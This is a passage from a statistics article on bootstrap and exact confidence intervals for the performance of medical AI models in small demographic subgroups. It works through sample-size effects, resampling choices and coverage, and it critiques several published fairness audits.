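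A significance test that treats replicates as data has the same fault, and a prominent audit may have used one. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CheXzero, a model that reads chest X-rays by comparing them with written descriptions. They measured how much more often it missed disease in one demographic group than in another, and compared these gaps with those of radiologists on 666 images. For one finding, they report a P value of $1.58\times10^{-206}$ from a rank-sum test of the difference between the model's gap and the radiologists'. A rank-sum test compares two lists of numbers, but each gap is a single number. They don't say in the methods section where the lists came from, but the 1,000 bootstrap replicates are the obvious candidate. If so, the P value mostly reflects the number of replicates,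 and 10,000 replicates from the same 666 images would have made it far smaller.

One of their intervals also looks too narrow. For "multiple nodules", a finding with 102 images, Yang and colleagues report that the model's miss rate differs between women and men by 24.1 percentage points, with an interval from 22.5 to 26.0. If 102 is the number of images that show the finding, sampling noise alone should make the interval extend at least eight points on either side of 24.1, however the images divide between the sexes. The gap may well be real, but the interval can't include all the noise in the estimate.

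### What more draws buy

Randomness in the replicates comes from which patients entered the test set and from the random draws. Increasing $B$ reduces only the randomness from the draws, so the interval for 9 of 12 settles at 50% to 100% instead of continuing to narrow.

The simulation error is easy to work out. The standard deviation of $B$ replicates has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2B}$, which is 2.2% for 1,000 draws. So the evaluator would get a standard error of 12.5 points give or take 0.3, which is plenty. The limits of a percentile interval are less stable, because they depend on the few replicates in the tails. The share of replicates that fall below the true 2.5% point has a standard deviation of

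$$\sqrt{\frac{0.025\times0.975}{B}},$$

which is about 0.5 percentage points when $B$ is 1,000. The nominal 2.5% limit therefore lands somewhere between the 1.5% and 3.5% points in 95% of runs. With 10,000 draws it lands between 2.2% and 2.8%.

With only 1,000 resamples, chance can change the published interval. In the subgroup, the upper limit is 100% because all 12 events are flagged in 3.2% of resamples, just above the 2.5% cutoff. In about one in eight runs of 1,000 resamples, that share falls below 2.5% by chance and the upper limit drops to 11 of 12, or 92%. Two evaluators with the same patients, model and method could therefore report 50% to 100% and 50% to 92% because they used different random seeds. With 10,000 resamples, this would almost never happen.

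The recommended number of draws, $B$, has risen as computers have become faster. Hesterberg recounts that in 1993 Efron and Tibshirani thought 200 draws, or even 25, were enough for a standard error, and 1,000 for a confidence interval. They argued that simulation error is small compared with the noise from having only one sample. Hesterberg agrees that it is small, and also that a low $B$ does little harm to coverage, because limits that are sometimes too wide and sometimes too narrow roughly balance out. But Hesterberg still recommends 10,000 draws for routine use, because two people who analyse the same data shouldn't get noticeably different answers, and calculates that about 15,000 would keep the 2.5% limit between the 2.25% and 2.75% points.

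André and colleagues used 9,999 bootstrap replicates, the default in the Python library SciPy. A number like this lets the interval's limits fall exactly on individual replicates instead of between two. They cut it to 3,499 for some metrics that were slow to compute on large samples. For a subgroup of 150 patients, 10,000 replicates take seconds on an ordinary computer, so there is little reason to stop at 1,000. Still, using only 1,000 is little reason to distrust a published interval.

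### What to draw

What to resample can matter much more than how many times to do it. Hesterberg's rule is to resample the way the researchers drew the original sample. If each patient appears once and the patients are a random sample, that means resampling patients. But many clinical datasets contain the same person several times, with a row for each visit, admission or image.

Suppose the 12 events in the subgroup were three admissions each for four people, and the model flagged all the admissions of three people and none of the fourth's. The sensitivity is still 9 of 12, but the evaluator has in effect observed 3 successes in 4 people. Resampling admissions gives a standard error of 12.5 points, as before. Resampling people, each with all their admissions, gives 21.7 points. The second figure is the right one for a claim about future patients, because a new test set would contain new people.

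In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023) tested models that predict suicide attempts and suicide deaths after an outpatient visit. One of their validation sets had about 4.6 million visits by 452,000 people, an average of about ten visits each. They drew 10,000 bootstrap samples of visits rather than patients, explaining that they wanted to represent variability in the population of visits.

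The reasoning has some appeal because a clinic would use the model at visits, but the resulting intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers formed the validation set by choosing 30% of patients at random and taking all their visits, so they randomly sampled patients rather than visits. A single suicide attempt also turns every visit in the 90 days before it into an event, so these events are not independent. This hardly matters for the overall AUROC of 0.858, which had an interval from 0.856 to 0.860. Even if a person's ten visits provided no more information than one, the interval would widen only to about 0.852 to 0.864. For Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, the best model had an AUROC of 0.844 with an interval from 0.821 to 0.866, and the same worst case would widen it to roughly 0.77 to 0.92.

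The other two audits have the same problem. It is smaller for Lu and colleagues, who mention that some hospital patients appear in their data more than once because of readmissions or long stays. Yang and colleagues sampled images, and their largest dataset has 357,167 images from 61,927 patients, an average of almost six each. They don't describe any step that keeps a patient's images together.

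Evaluators must also choose whether to draw from the subgroup alone or from the whole test set. Lu and colleagues drew within each subgroup, so its size never changed. Yang and colleagues drew from the whole dataset and recomputed every subgroup metric, and every gap, on each resample. In the invented test set, drawing from all 5,000 patients would make the subgroup's size vary, mostly between about 126 and 174, and its number of events would mostly fall between 6 and 19. The standard error of the sensitivity would rise only from 12.5 to about 13 points. Drawing from the whole set helps when subgroups overlap, because separate draws would ignore the fact that they share patients. Shortreed and colleagues, for example, counted patients who reported several races in each of those groups.

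Whether to fix the number of events depends on the metric. Sensitivity, the false positive rate and AUROC are all conditional on the outcome, so an evaluator can draw the 12 patients with the event and the 138 without it separately and lose little. Positive predictive value and the observed/expected ratio depend on how many events occurred, and that number is itself partly luck. Over repeated samples of 150 patients with an 8% event rate, the number of events has a standard deviation of 3.3, or 28% of its average of 12. An evaluator who holds it at 12 removes most of the noise from the observed/expected ratio and gets an interval that is much too narrow. (If the researchers had recruited a fixed number of patients with and without the event, holding the numbers fixed would be correct, but then the observed/expected ratio would say nothing about the real population anyway.)

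| Audit | Draws | What the auditors drew | Drawn from | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 1,000 | patient records, some patients repeated | each subgroup | basic |
| Shortreed and colleagues | 10,000 | visits | not stated for subgroups | type not stated |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 | images | whole dataset | type not stated |

If the number of events is free to vary, some resamples of a very small subgroup contain no events, so their sensitivity is undefined (zero divided by zero). With $k$ events, this happens in roughly a share $e^{-k}$ of resamples, which is negligible for 12 events, about 5% for three and 37% for one. Lu and colleagues discarded such resamples. One of their primary care subgroups had 20 patients and a single event, which the model missed. Sensitivity was undefined in about 36% of its resamples and zero in the rest, so they report an interval from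 0% to 0%. They report the same interval for a hospital subgroup in which a model missed all 13 events, because no resample can contain an event the model detected if the test set has none.

Shortreed and colleagues did not compute intervals where events were too scarce, as with suicide deaths among American Indian and Alaska Native, Black, and Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. Among Black patients, a suicide death followed about 0.002% of specialty visits, or roughly eight visits in the validation set. Omitting the interval is more honest than printing one of zero width, but a reader might take the gap in the chart for a technicality and not realize that the data provide almost no information about these patients.

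### The bootstrap that refits the model

In some papers, "bootstrap validation with 1,000 resamples" refers to a different procedure. Developers without a separate test set use it to correct the optimism in a model's score on its own development data. Efron's 1979 paper included a version for a rule that sorts observations into two classes.

The developers first build the model on all their data and measure its apparent performance. They then draw a resample and build a new model on it from scratch, repeating every step, including any selection of variables. They measure the new model on the resample it came from and again on the original data. The first score is usually higher, and the difference is one estimate of the optimism. Averaging over $B$ resamples gives

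$$\text{corrected}=\text{apparent}-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\text{score on resample }b-\text{score on original data}\right).$$

If the apparent AUROC is 0.85, and the refitted models average 0.88 on their own resamples and 0.83 on the original data, the optimism is 0.05 and the corrected AUROC is 0.80.

Optimism correction uses the average over the resamples, whereas the bootstrap of a test set uses the spread, and its average adds nothing. The spread of the 1,000 optimism estimates describes how much the correction varies between refits, so it is not a standard error for the corrected AUROC. A reader who finds "1,000 bootstraps" beside a subgroup result should therefore first check whether the model was rebuilt in each one. If it was, the reported number may be a corrected estimate with no interval.

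## Why are the intervals for small subgroups so wide?

In the invented subgroup, where the model flagged 9 of 12 events, the percentile bootstrap interval for sensitivity runs from 50% to 100%. It is this wide because the subgroup has only 12 events.

### The square-root law

Give each patient who had the event a score of 1 if the model flags them and 0 if it misses them. If the true sensitivity is $p$, this score has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. Sensitivity measured on $k$ events is the average of $k$ such scores. For independent patients the variances add, so the sum of the scores has variance $kp(1-p)$. Dividing the sum by $k$ divides its variance by $k^2$, which gives

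$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}.$$

If the true sensitivity is 80%, the standard error of an estimate from $k$ events is $0.4/\sqrt{k}$. That is 11.5 percentage points for the subgroup, which has 12 events, and 2.0 points for the other patients, who have 388. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, which is roughly 23 points for the subgroup and 4 points for the other patients.

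Because $k$ is under a square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many events. For the subgroup, that means 48 events, or 600 patients at an 8% event rate. If the subgroup stays at 3% of the test set, the whole set would have to grow from 5,000 patients to 20,000. Matching the larger group's 2.0 points would take a test set of about 162,000 patients.

Extra patients narrow the subgroup's interval much more when they are all recruited from that subgroup. Twelve more events there would cut the standard error of its sensitivity from 11.5 to 8.2 points, while twelve more in the larger group would cut that group's by 0.03 points. The same law applies to other metrics, as André and colleagues note that interval widths are typically proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

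The formula has no term for the group's share of the population. *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models*, a study of patients with type 2 diabetes, left Asian patients and some others out of its fairness comparison because they were only 6% of the cohort, which might "introduce large variability". How much variability a 6% share introduces depends on the size of the cohort. If 8% of patients have an event, a group that makes up 6% of a 5,000-patient cohort has 24 events, and the standard error for a sensitivity of 80% is 8.2 percentage points. In a cohort of 500,000, the group has 2,400 events and the standard error is 0.8 points.

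The standard error also depends on the true value, because $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50%. With 12 events, the standard error is 6.3 points if the true sensitivity is 95% and 14.4 points if it is 50%. So if a model works worse in a small group, the estimate for that group will usually be less precise too.

### Each metric has its own sample size

The formula also applies to the false positive rate and positive predictive value, but $k$ then counts different patients. Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 80%, a false positive rate of 20% and an AUROC of 0.80 in both groups of the invented test set. It would then flag about 37 patients in the subgroup and 1,203 of the other patients.

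| Metric | Patients who count | Number in subgroup | Standard error | Number in the rest | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | with the event | 12 | 11.5 points | 388 | 2.0 points |
| False positive rate | without the event | 138 | 3.4 points | 4,462 | 0.6 points |
| Positive predictive value | flagged | 37 | 7.2 points | 1,203 | 1.3 points |
| AUROC | mostly those with the event | 12 | 0.078 | 388 | 0.014 |

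An evaluator could therefore estimate fairly precisely how often the model raises a false alarm in this subgroup, but would learn very little about how often it misses a sick patient. Readers can't see this difference if a paper reports only that the subgroup has 150 patients.

The total number of patients in a subgroup can also be a poor guide to interval width when event rates differ between groups. *Development and validation of a digital biomarker for peripheral artery disease* (Ramsis, Fascetti and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a model that detects narrowed leg arteries from a light sensor on the toe. The cohort had 207 Asian patients, 50 of whom had the disease, and 126 Black patients, 51 of whom had it. Sensitivity would be about equally precise in the two groups, because it depends only on patients with the disease. The false positive rate would be less precise for Black patients, because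 only 75 of them were free of the disease, compared with 157 Asian patients.

Even these counts can be too generous when a person appears in the data more than once. The same study gives subgroup sizes in signals, of which there are 5,237 from 2,362 people, because each leg has its own signal and some patients came back. If every person contributes $m$ records and the results for one person's records have correlation $\rho$, the true standard error is larger than the formula's by a factor of

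$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

At 2.2 signals per person, a correlation of 0.5 between a person's signals makes the standard error 27% larger, and perfect correlation makes it 49% larger. Ramsis and colleagues reported no result for patients of unknown sex because they had only four signals from two people.

The number of people in each group sometimes explains only a small part of an interval's width. *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance* compared a model's AUROC between groups of the same 151 people. The gap between 74 women and 77 men was −0.043, with a 95% Bayesian interval from −0.059 to −0.028. The gap between 20 people who were non-White or Hispanic and 131 non-Hispanic White people was −0.131, with an interval from −0.222 to −0.057. The variance of a gap is the sum of the two groups' variances, so based on group sizes alone, the second interval should be about 1.5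 times as wide as the first, but it is more than five times as wide. The number of lapses in each group and the variation among its members could both contribute to this.

### AUROC and the rarer outcome

AUROC is an average over pairs of patients, and pairs that share a patient are not independent. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a standard error that allows for this. With $A$ for the true AUROC, $n_1$ patients with the event and $n_0$ without it,

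$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1n_0}}.$$

The term $A(1-A)$ is the variance of a single pair, as for a proportion. $Q_1$ is the chance that two random patients with the event both get a higher predicted risk than one random patient without it, so $Q_1-A^2$ is the covariance of two pairs that share the patient without the event. $Q_2$ is the chance that one random patient with the event gets a higher predicted risk than both of two random patients without it, so $Q_2-A^2$ is the covariance of two pairs that share the patient with the event.

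$Q_1$ and $Q_2$ depend on how the predicted risks are distributed. Hanley and McNeil found that the exact shape makes little difference, and suggested the values that follow from exponential distributions:

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

At an AUROC of 0.80, the two covariances are 0.027 and 0.071. For the invented subgroup, the numerator is $0.16+11\times0.027+137\times0.071$, or about 10.2, of which the last term is 9.7. Dividing by the 1,656 pairs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.078.

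When patients without the event greatly outnumber those with it, little besides that last term matters, and the standard error is close to $0.27/\sqrt{n_1}$. Adding unlimited patients without the event would lower the subgroup's standard error only from 0.078 to 0.077, while adding twelve patients with the event would lower it to 0.056.

| Events | Non-events at an 8% event rate | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval | Standard error with equal numbers of events and non-events |
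|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 0.086 | 0.63 to 0.97 | 0.102 |
| 30 | 345 | 0.050 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 1,150 | 0.027 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.031 |
| 300 | 3,450 | 0.016 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.018 |

With 10 events, the interval covers everything from a mediocre model to an almost perfect one.

Hanley and McNeil describe their formula as slightly conservative, but it can be more conservative than that when the numbers of people with and without the outcome are very unequal. If the predicted risks followed two bell curves of equal width, one for each of these groups, the invented subgroup's standard error would be about 0.066 instead of 0.078. The formula is good enough for judging whether a subgroup result is worth reading, but an evaluator who has the data should bootstrap the interval instead.

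A real audit shows how both the number of events and the AUROC itself affect interval width. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* tested a model on 9,806 intensive care patients, using 1,000 bootstrap resamples for each interval. The event counts below are calculated from its group sizes and death rates.

| Subgroup | Patients | Deaths | AUROC | 95% interval |
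|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6,465 | 608 | 0.888 | 0.877 to 0.900 |
| Black | 895 | 69 | 0.906 | 0.872 to 0.936 |
| Hispanic | 348 | 28 | 0.878 | 0.808 to 0.937 |
| Asian | 272 | 33 | 0.881 | 0.827 to 0.931 |
| Aged 18 to 49 | 1,968 | 114 | 0.955 | 0.942 to 0.968 |
| Aged 80 or over | 1,840 | 315 | 0.853 | 0.829 to 0.875 |

The Hispanic group has 76 more patients than the Asian group but about five fewer deaths, and its interval is wider. Older patients have a wider interval than younger patients, even though nearly three times as many of them died. This is because the model ranks younger patients much better, and an AUROC estimate, like a proportion, becomes less noisy as it approaches 1.

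### How combining attributes shrinks a group

Splitting patients by several attributes quickly shrinks the subgroups, because the shares multiply. If a racial group makes up 13% of a cohort, half of its members are men, and a fifth of those men fall in a given age band, the resulting subgroup is 1.3% of the cohort. African American men between 39 and 52 make up the same share in the example from Miller and colleagues.

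In a representative test set of 5,000 patients, a group of men that makes up 1.3% of the population would have 65 members. At an 8% event rate, about five of them would have the event, so an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a standard error of 17.5 percentage points. An evaluator would need a test set of about 11,500 patients to expect 12 events in this group, and about 96,000 to expect 100.

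Real groups are also very uneven in size. Among the diabetes patients in the test set of Herlihy and colleagues, 8 of the 32 subgroups have fewer than 10 people, whereas an even split would put 156 in each. The test set includes 2,689 women, 620 of whom are over 80, and 6 of those are Hispanic. Narrowing the group from women over 80 to Hispanic women over 80 shrinks it by a factor of about 100, which would make an interval about ten times as wide if the square-root law still held for such small numbers.

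Herlihy and colleagues measure how often the model selects a group's patients for extra care and how often it misses patients who are later readmitted to hospital. All six women count towards the selection rate, but only those who were readmitted count towards the miss rate. If the true readmission rate were 10%, a sample of six would contain no readmitted patients 53% of the time, and the miss rate would be undefined.

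### Twelve patients and two models

*Unsupervised Coverage Sampling to Enhance Clinical Chart Review Coverage* (Wang, Hurst and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of how a dozen patients can affect a subgroup table. During the pandemic, Duke University's hospitals tested every patient they admitted for the coronavirus, and many who tested positive had come in for another reason. The researchers wanted a model that identifies from a patient's record whether COVID-19 was the reason for the admission. Training it required a specialist to read charts and label them by hand.

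They compared two ways of choosing 100 charts to label. One was simple random sampling. The other, which they call coverage sampling, groups patients with similar clinical data into clusters and then draws equally from each. They trained one model on each set of charts and tested both on the same 441 patients.

| Subgroup | Patients | AUROC, random charts | AUROC, coverage sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
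| Everyone | 441 | 0.726 (0.680 to 0.772) | 0.747 (0.701 to 0.793) |
| Women | 220 | 0.724 (0.659 to 0.784) | 0.763 (0.695 to 0.824) |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 211 | 0.730 (0.660 to 0.791) | 0.736 (0.664 to 0.802) |
| Hispanic | 30 | 0.828 (0.674 to 0.963) | 0.850 (0.692 to 0.973) |
| Self-pay | 22 | 0.642 (0.423 to 0.857) | 0.733 (0.485 to 0.923) |
| Other races | 12 | 0.611 (0.222 to 0.944) | 0.925 (0.778 to 1) |
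| Children | printed as 2 | 0.609 (0.312 to 0.875) | 0.656 (0.312 to 0.937) |

The widths follow the square-root law quite well. The first interval for everyone is 0.092 wide. Scaling it to 22 patients predicts a width of 0.41, and the actual width is 0.43. For 12 patients, the predicted width is 0.56 and the actual width is 0.72.

In the "other races" row, AUROC rises from 0.611 to 0.925, which Wang and colleagues call a substantial improvement. Both columns use the same 12 patients, so chance in who entered the test set can't explain the rise by itself. The models also differ because they were trained on different charts. But with only 12 patients, the difference looks far more impressive than it is. The printed values fit a group with 27 pairs of patients with opposite outcomes, which means three patients had one outcome and nine had the other. Each of the three belongs to nine pairs,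 a third of the total, so moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUROC by 0.33, more than the whole rise of 0.314.

The two intervals overlap between 0.778 and 0.944, but this overlap doesn't show whether the models differ, because part of the noise cancels when two models score the same patients. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to allow for this. The right calculation here would resample the 12 patients, evaluate both models on each resample, and put an interval around the difference. Wang and colleagues report that the differences between the two models within demographic groups were not statistically significant.

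Even a clear difference would only show that one model beat the other on these patients. To attribute the difference to coverage sampling, the researchers would have to draw several sets of 100 charts with each method, since another random 100 might also have produced a better model. They did repeat the comparison in simulations with 250 artificial datasets. When the population contained small subgroups, coverage sampling raised AUROC by about 0.03 to 0.05, which makes a true gain of 0.31 from the same method hard to believe.

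The interval around 0.925 is also much narrower than the one around 0.611, even though both come from the same 12 people. This is again because intervals narrow as the AUROC approaches 1, but here the calculation uses the estimated AUROC because the true one is unknown. An estimate that is high by luck therefore also has a reassuringly narrow interval. *Ensemble learning approach with explainable AI for improved heart disease prediction* reports near-perfect AUROCs in several subgroups of a small heart disease dataset and reasonably attributes them to the size of the subgroups.

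The row for children can't be right as printed. Two patients form at most one pair, so their AUROC could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and no resample could produce 0.312 or 0.875. The four age groups in the table add up to 431 patients, ten short of 441, so the "2" is almost certainly a 12 that lost its first digit. The AUROCs point the same way. All six printed values match, to within rounding, what 32 pairs can produce, and 12 patients form 32 pairs when four have one outcome and eight have the other. (Another table in the paper counts 11 children, but no split of 11 patients fits the printed values.)

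## When does the bootstrap interval itself fail?

A wide interval is at least a sign that a subgroup is small, but the bootstrap can also produce a very narrow interval for a tiny one. Suppose the model had flagged all 12 of the invented subgroup's events instead of 9. Every resample would then contain only flagged patients, so all 10,000 replicates would equal 100%, and the percentile, basic and normal intervals would all run from 100% to 100%. The BCa interval would be undefined because leaving out any one patient doesn't change the estimate, which makes the acceleration zero divided by zero.

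Nobody should conclude from 12 patients that a model never misses. But the bootstrap can't supply a missed patient that the test set lacks.

### Asking which true values fit the data

The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, avoids this problem by covering the true sensitivities that could plausibly have produced 12 out of 12. If the true sensitivity is $p$, the model flags all 12 events with probability $p^{12}$. This probability is 2.5% at $p=73.5\%$ and smaller at lower values, so the interval runs from 73.5% to 100%. In general, the lower limit is the true value at which a result at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the true value at which a result at least as low has a 2.5% chance. For 9 of 12, the interval runs from 43% to 95%.

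The Wilson interval approximates this with the standard error. It contains every $p$ for which the observed sensitivity $\hat p$ lies within 1.96 standard errors of $p$, and it computes the standard error from $p$ and not from $\hat p$. With $k$ events and $z=1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2k}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{k}+\dfrac{z^2}{4k^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{k}}.$$

When a model detects 9 of 12 cases, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity is 47% to 91%. The interval extends further below 75% than above it because the standard error is 14 percentage points at a true sensitivity of 47% but only 8 at 91%. For 12 of 12, the lower limit is $12/(12+z^2)$, or about 76%.

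With 12 events there are only 13 possible results, so we can calculate each method's coverage exactly. For a given true sensitivity, coverage is the total probability of the results whose intervals contain that sensitivity.

| True sensitivity | Chance that all 12 are flagged | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.9% | 91.2% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 90% | 28.2% | 71.3% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
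| 95% | 54.0% | 45.7% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 99% | 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6% | 99.4% |

The percentile interval for sensitivity becomes less reliable as the model's true sensitivity approaches 100%. If the true sensitivity is 95% and the subgroup has 13 or fewer events, the model flags every event in more than half of all test sets. Every bootstrap resample then also gives a sensitivity of 100%, so the interval contains only that value and misses the true one. The subgroup would need 72 events before the chance of this fell below 1 in 40.

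The Wilson interval can also miss the true value. For 11 of 12, it ends at 98.5%, so it excludes a true value of 99%. Clopper-Pearson never falls below 95% coverage, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary. Wilson is a reasonable default for sensitivity, the false positive rate and positive predictive value, and Clopper-Pearson suits an evaluator who needs that guarantee of coverage. In the larger group of the invented test set, where the model flagged 310 of 388 events, the choice hardly matters because all three intervals run from about 76% to 84%.

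The percentile interval is also a little too narrow when the model misses some events. The bootstrap variance is $\hat p(1-\hat p)/k$, and on average

$$E\left[\hat p(1-\hat p)\right]=p(1-p)\left(1-\frac1k\right).$$

On average, the bootstrap understates the variance of the estimated sensitivity by a twelfth with 12 events and by a third with 3. With a single event, its variance estimate is always zero, whatever the true sensitivity.

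The formulas do worse than the bootstrap in two common situations. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals assume that rows are independent, so they are too narrow when several rows belong to one person. The bootstrap can avoid this by resampling people instead of rows. The formulas also assume that the decision threshold was fixed in advance, but evaluators sometimes use the test set to pick a threshold that gives, for example, a 20% false positive rate, and then report the sensitivity at that threshold. Simulations in *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) show that the Wilson interval generally has poor coverage in this case, because it ignores the noise in the choice of threshold. The bootstrap interval did well except at the lowest false positive rates.

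### Resamples without any events

If the number of events can vary between resamples, some resamples of a very small subgroup will contain no events. This happens in about 5% of resamples when the subgroup has 3 events and 37% when it has 1. Sensitivity and AUROC are undefined in these resamples, so the software has to handle them in some way.

By default, the R package pROC avoids resamples without events. According to R Documentation's *Compute the confidence interval of the AUC*, its bootstrap draws patients with and without the event separately, so each resample has as many events as the test set. If the user turns this off, the package records a missing value for each resample without events, ignores those resamples and prints a warning. *one_boot_auc function* (2020) describes the same approach for the bootstrap that refits the model, where a resample on which the fit fails becomes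 a missing value and is left out of the later calculation. In Python, scikit-fingerprints' *skfp.metrics.auroc score* lets users choose whether the function stops with an error, returns a missing value or returns a fixed number such as 0.5 or 1.0 when all outcomes are the same.

Substituting a fixed number is the worst of these options for a bootstrap interval. With 3 events, 5% of the replicates would equal that number, which is more than the 2.5% that a percentile interval cuts from each end. If the number is 0.5, the lower limit cannot exceed 0.5, however well the model ranks the patients. If it is 1.0, the upper limit is always 1.0.

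Dropping the resamples without events means the interval describes only test sets in which at least one event occurred. This is defensible for sensitivity, which is undefined when there are none. But it doesn't help when a subgroup has a single event, because all the remaining replicates then have the same sensitivity. This is how Lu and colleagues arrived at an interval from 0% to 0%.

Dropping those resamples for every metric does more damage, because a resample with no events still has a valid observed/expected ratio of zero. Dropping them raises the average number of events per resample from 3 to about 3.2 in a subgroup with 3 events, and from 1 to about 1.6 in a subgroup with 1 event. The bootstrap distribution of the ratio then centres almost 60% too high in the smaller subgroup, and its lower tail is missing. An evaluator should drop resamples separately for each metric and report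 the number dropped.

R Documentation suggests that resampling patients with and without the event separately could be safer when events are rare. This does keep the calculation from breaking down, but the resulting interval can be far too narrow. Suppose a subgroup has 1 patient with the event and 138 without, and the patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than 110 of the others, for an AUROC of 0.80. Every resample contains that same patient, so the replicates vary only because of the other 138, and the interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.86. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the standard error should be about 0.27, nearly eight times what this bootstrap gives, because a different patient with the event could have ranked almost anywhere. The narrow interval is therefore more misleading than the missing values and warning that ordinary resampling would produce.

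### Coverage in 228 imaging examples

The exact calculation above covers one metric and a few true values. André and colleagues measured coverage for 19 real models on each of 12 image classification tasks, such as classifying X-rays and skin lesions. For each of the 228 model-task combinations, they drew 10,000 artificial test sets at every sample size from 10 to 250 images. For some metrics they used up to 1,000 or 5,000 images, with 3,500 test sets each.

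With 10 images, the median coverage for accuracy (the share of images classified correctly) was close to 95% for Wilson, 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa. Wilson's intervals were no wider than the others. BCa's low coverage matters in practice because it is the default method in SciPy's bootstrap function. The differences were meaningful only below about 25 images. All 12 tasks used whole test sets, not demographic subgroups, but accuracy is a proportion, as is sensitivity. For sensitivity, 10 images correspond to 10 events, and many clinical subgroups have about that few events even when they include over 100 patients.

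An interval can also have good coverage while still being too wide to be useful. The shortfall in coverage shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, while the width shrinks only with $1/\sqrt n$. With 50 images, the percentile interval for accuracy reached about 94% coverage, but an interval around an accuracy of 80% is still 22 points wide at that size. André and colleagues found that classification metrics typically need about 250 images to reach a width of 0.1. For sensitivity, that means 250 events, or about 3,100 patients in a subgroup with an 8% event rate.

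For AUROC, the percentile interval reached 92.5% coverage with about 25 images in the median case, and BCa did better than percentile in small samples. Narrow intervals needed far more data, and even 1,000 images were not enough for a width of 0.05. These figures are probably optimistic for a clinical subgroup because many of the imaging tasks had fairly balanced classes, whereas 25 patients with an 8% event rate would include about two events.

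Median coverage also doesn't show how low coverage fell in the worst cases. André and colleagues examined these cases for the percentile interval with 50 images. All 15 coverage failures for accuracy came from imbalanced datasets, where some classes were much more common than others. The worst seven came from a skin lesion task in which 98% of the images belonged to one class. Those seven models each had an accuracy of about 98%, and their intervals had coverage between 57% and 69%.

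The cause is almost certainly the same as in the case of 12 out of 12. A model that put every image in the common class would have an accuracy of 98.2%. It would make no mistakes in about 41% of test sets of 50 images. In those test sets the interval would have zero width and miss the true accuracy, so coverage could not exceed 59%. Six of the seven models had coverage between 57% and 59%.

André and colleagues warn that no method can fix class imbalance. This is right for metrics that depend on the rare class, but seems too pessimistic for accuracy. With a true accuracy of 98% and 50 images, the Wilson interval has about 92% coverage. Balanced accuracy, however, averages the share of correct classifications over the classes, so in the skin lesion task half of it depends on the rare 2% of images. About 41% of test sets of 50 images would contain none of those, and another 37% would contain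 exactly one. Thirteen of the 19 models had failures there, with coverage between 8% and 50%. This is the closest the imaging study comes to a small subgroup with few events, and it is where the percentile interval did worst.

These simulations are limited because their "true" values come from distributions fitted to each model's outputs, although the main results held up when the researchers changed the fitting method. The simulations also assume that images are independent, as if each came from a different patient.

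### Groups of 2 and 12 people

Ferrara and colleagues are much more critical of the bootstrap. They argue that in small groups it has the same faults as large-sample intervals, which are the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Their example uses US census data and a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The metric is the share of a group predicted to earn more than $50,000, minus the share among everyone else. They compared both kinds of interval with a Bayesian one at four group sizes.

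| People in the group | Large-sample interval | Bootstrap interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 points | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −20.3 to 7.3 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

In the group of 2, the model evidently predicted a high income for neither person. The estimated share is 0% and its estimated variance is zero, so the only remaining noise comes from the comparison group of thousands. Both methods therefore report a disadvantage of about 20 points with a margin of less than one point, even though the group has only two people. Ferrara and colleagues write that the bootstrap closely tracks the large-sample interval even in small groups. The two intervals match for the group of 2 but differ more for the group of 12. There,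 the large-sample interval extends to −27 points, which would require a negative share of high earners, while the bootstrap interval stops where the share reaches zero.

Their alternative is a Dirichlet-multinomial model. Each person in the test set falls into one of four cells: inside or outside the group, with a favourable or an unfavourable prediction. The cell counts follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. The prior for the four unknown true shares is a Dirichlet distribution with all four parameters equal to 1, which treats every possible combination of shares as equally plausible. The posterior, the updated distribution after seeing the data, is also a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters equal to the cell counts plus 1. The evaluator draws many sets of four shares from the posterior, computes the gap from each set, and takes the middle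 95% of the gaps as the interval.

The extra 1 in each cell prevents a zero-width interval because it gives every outcome a nonzero probability. The method also works for sensitivity if the evaluator counts only patients with the event. The posterior for one group's sensitivity is then a beta distribution, which needs no simulation. If the model flags 9 patients and misses 3, the distribution's parameters are 10 and 4, and the interval is 46% to 91%, almost the same as Wilson's. If it flags all 12, the interval is 75% to 99.8%.

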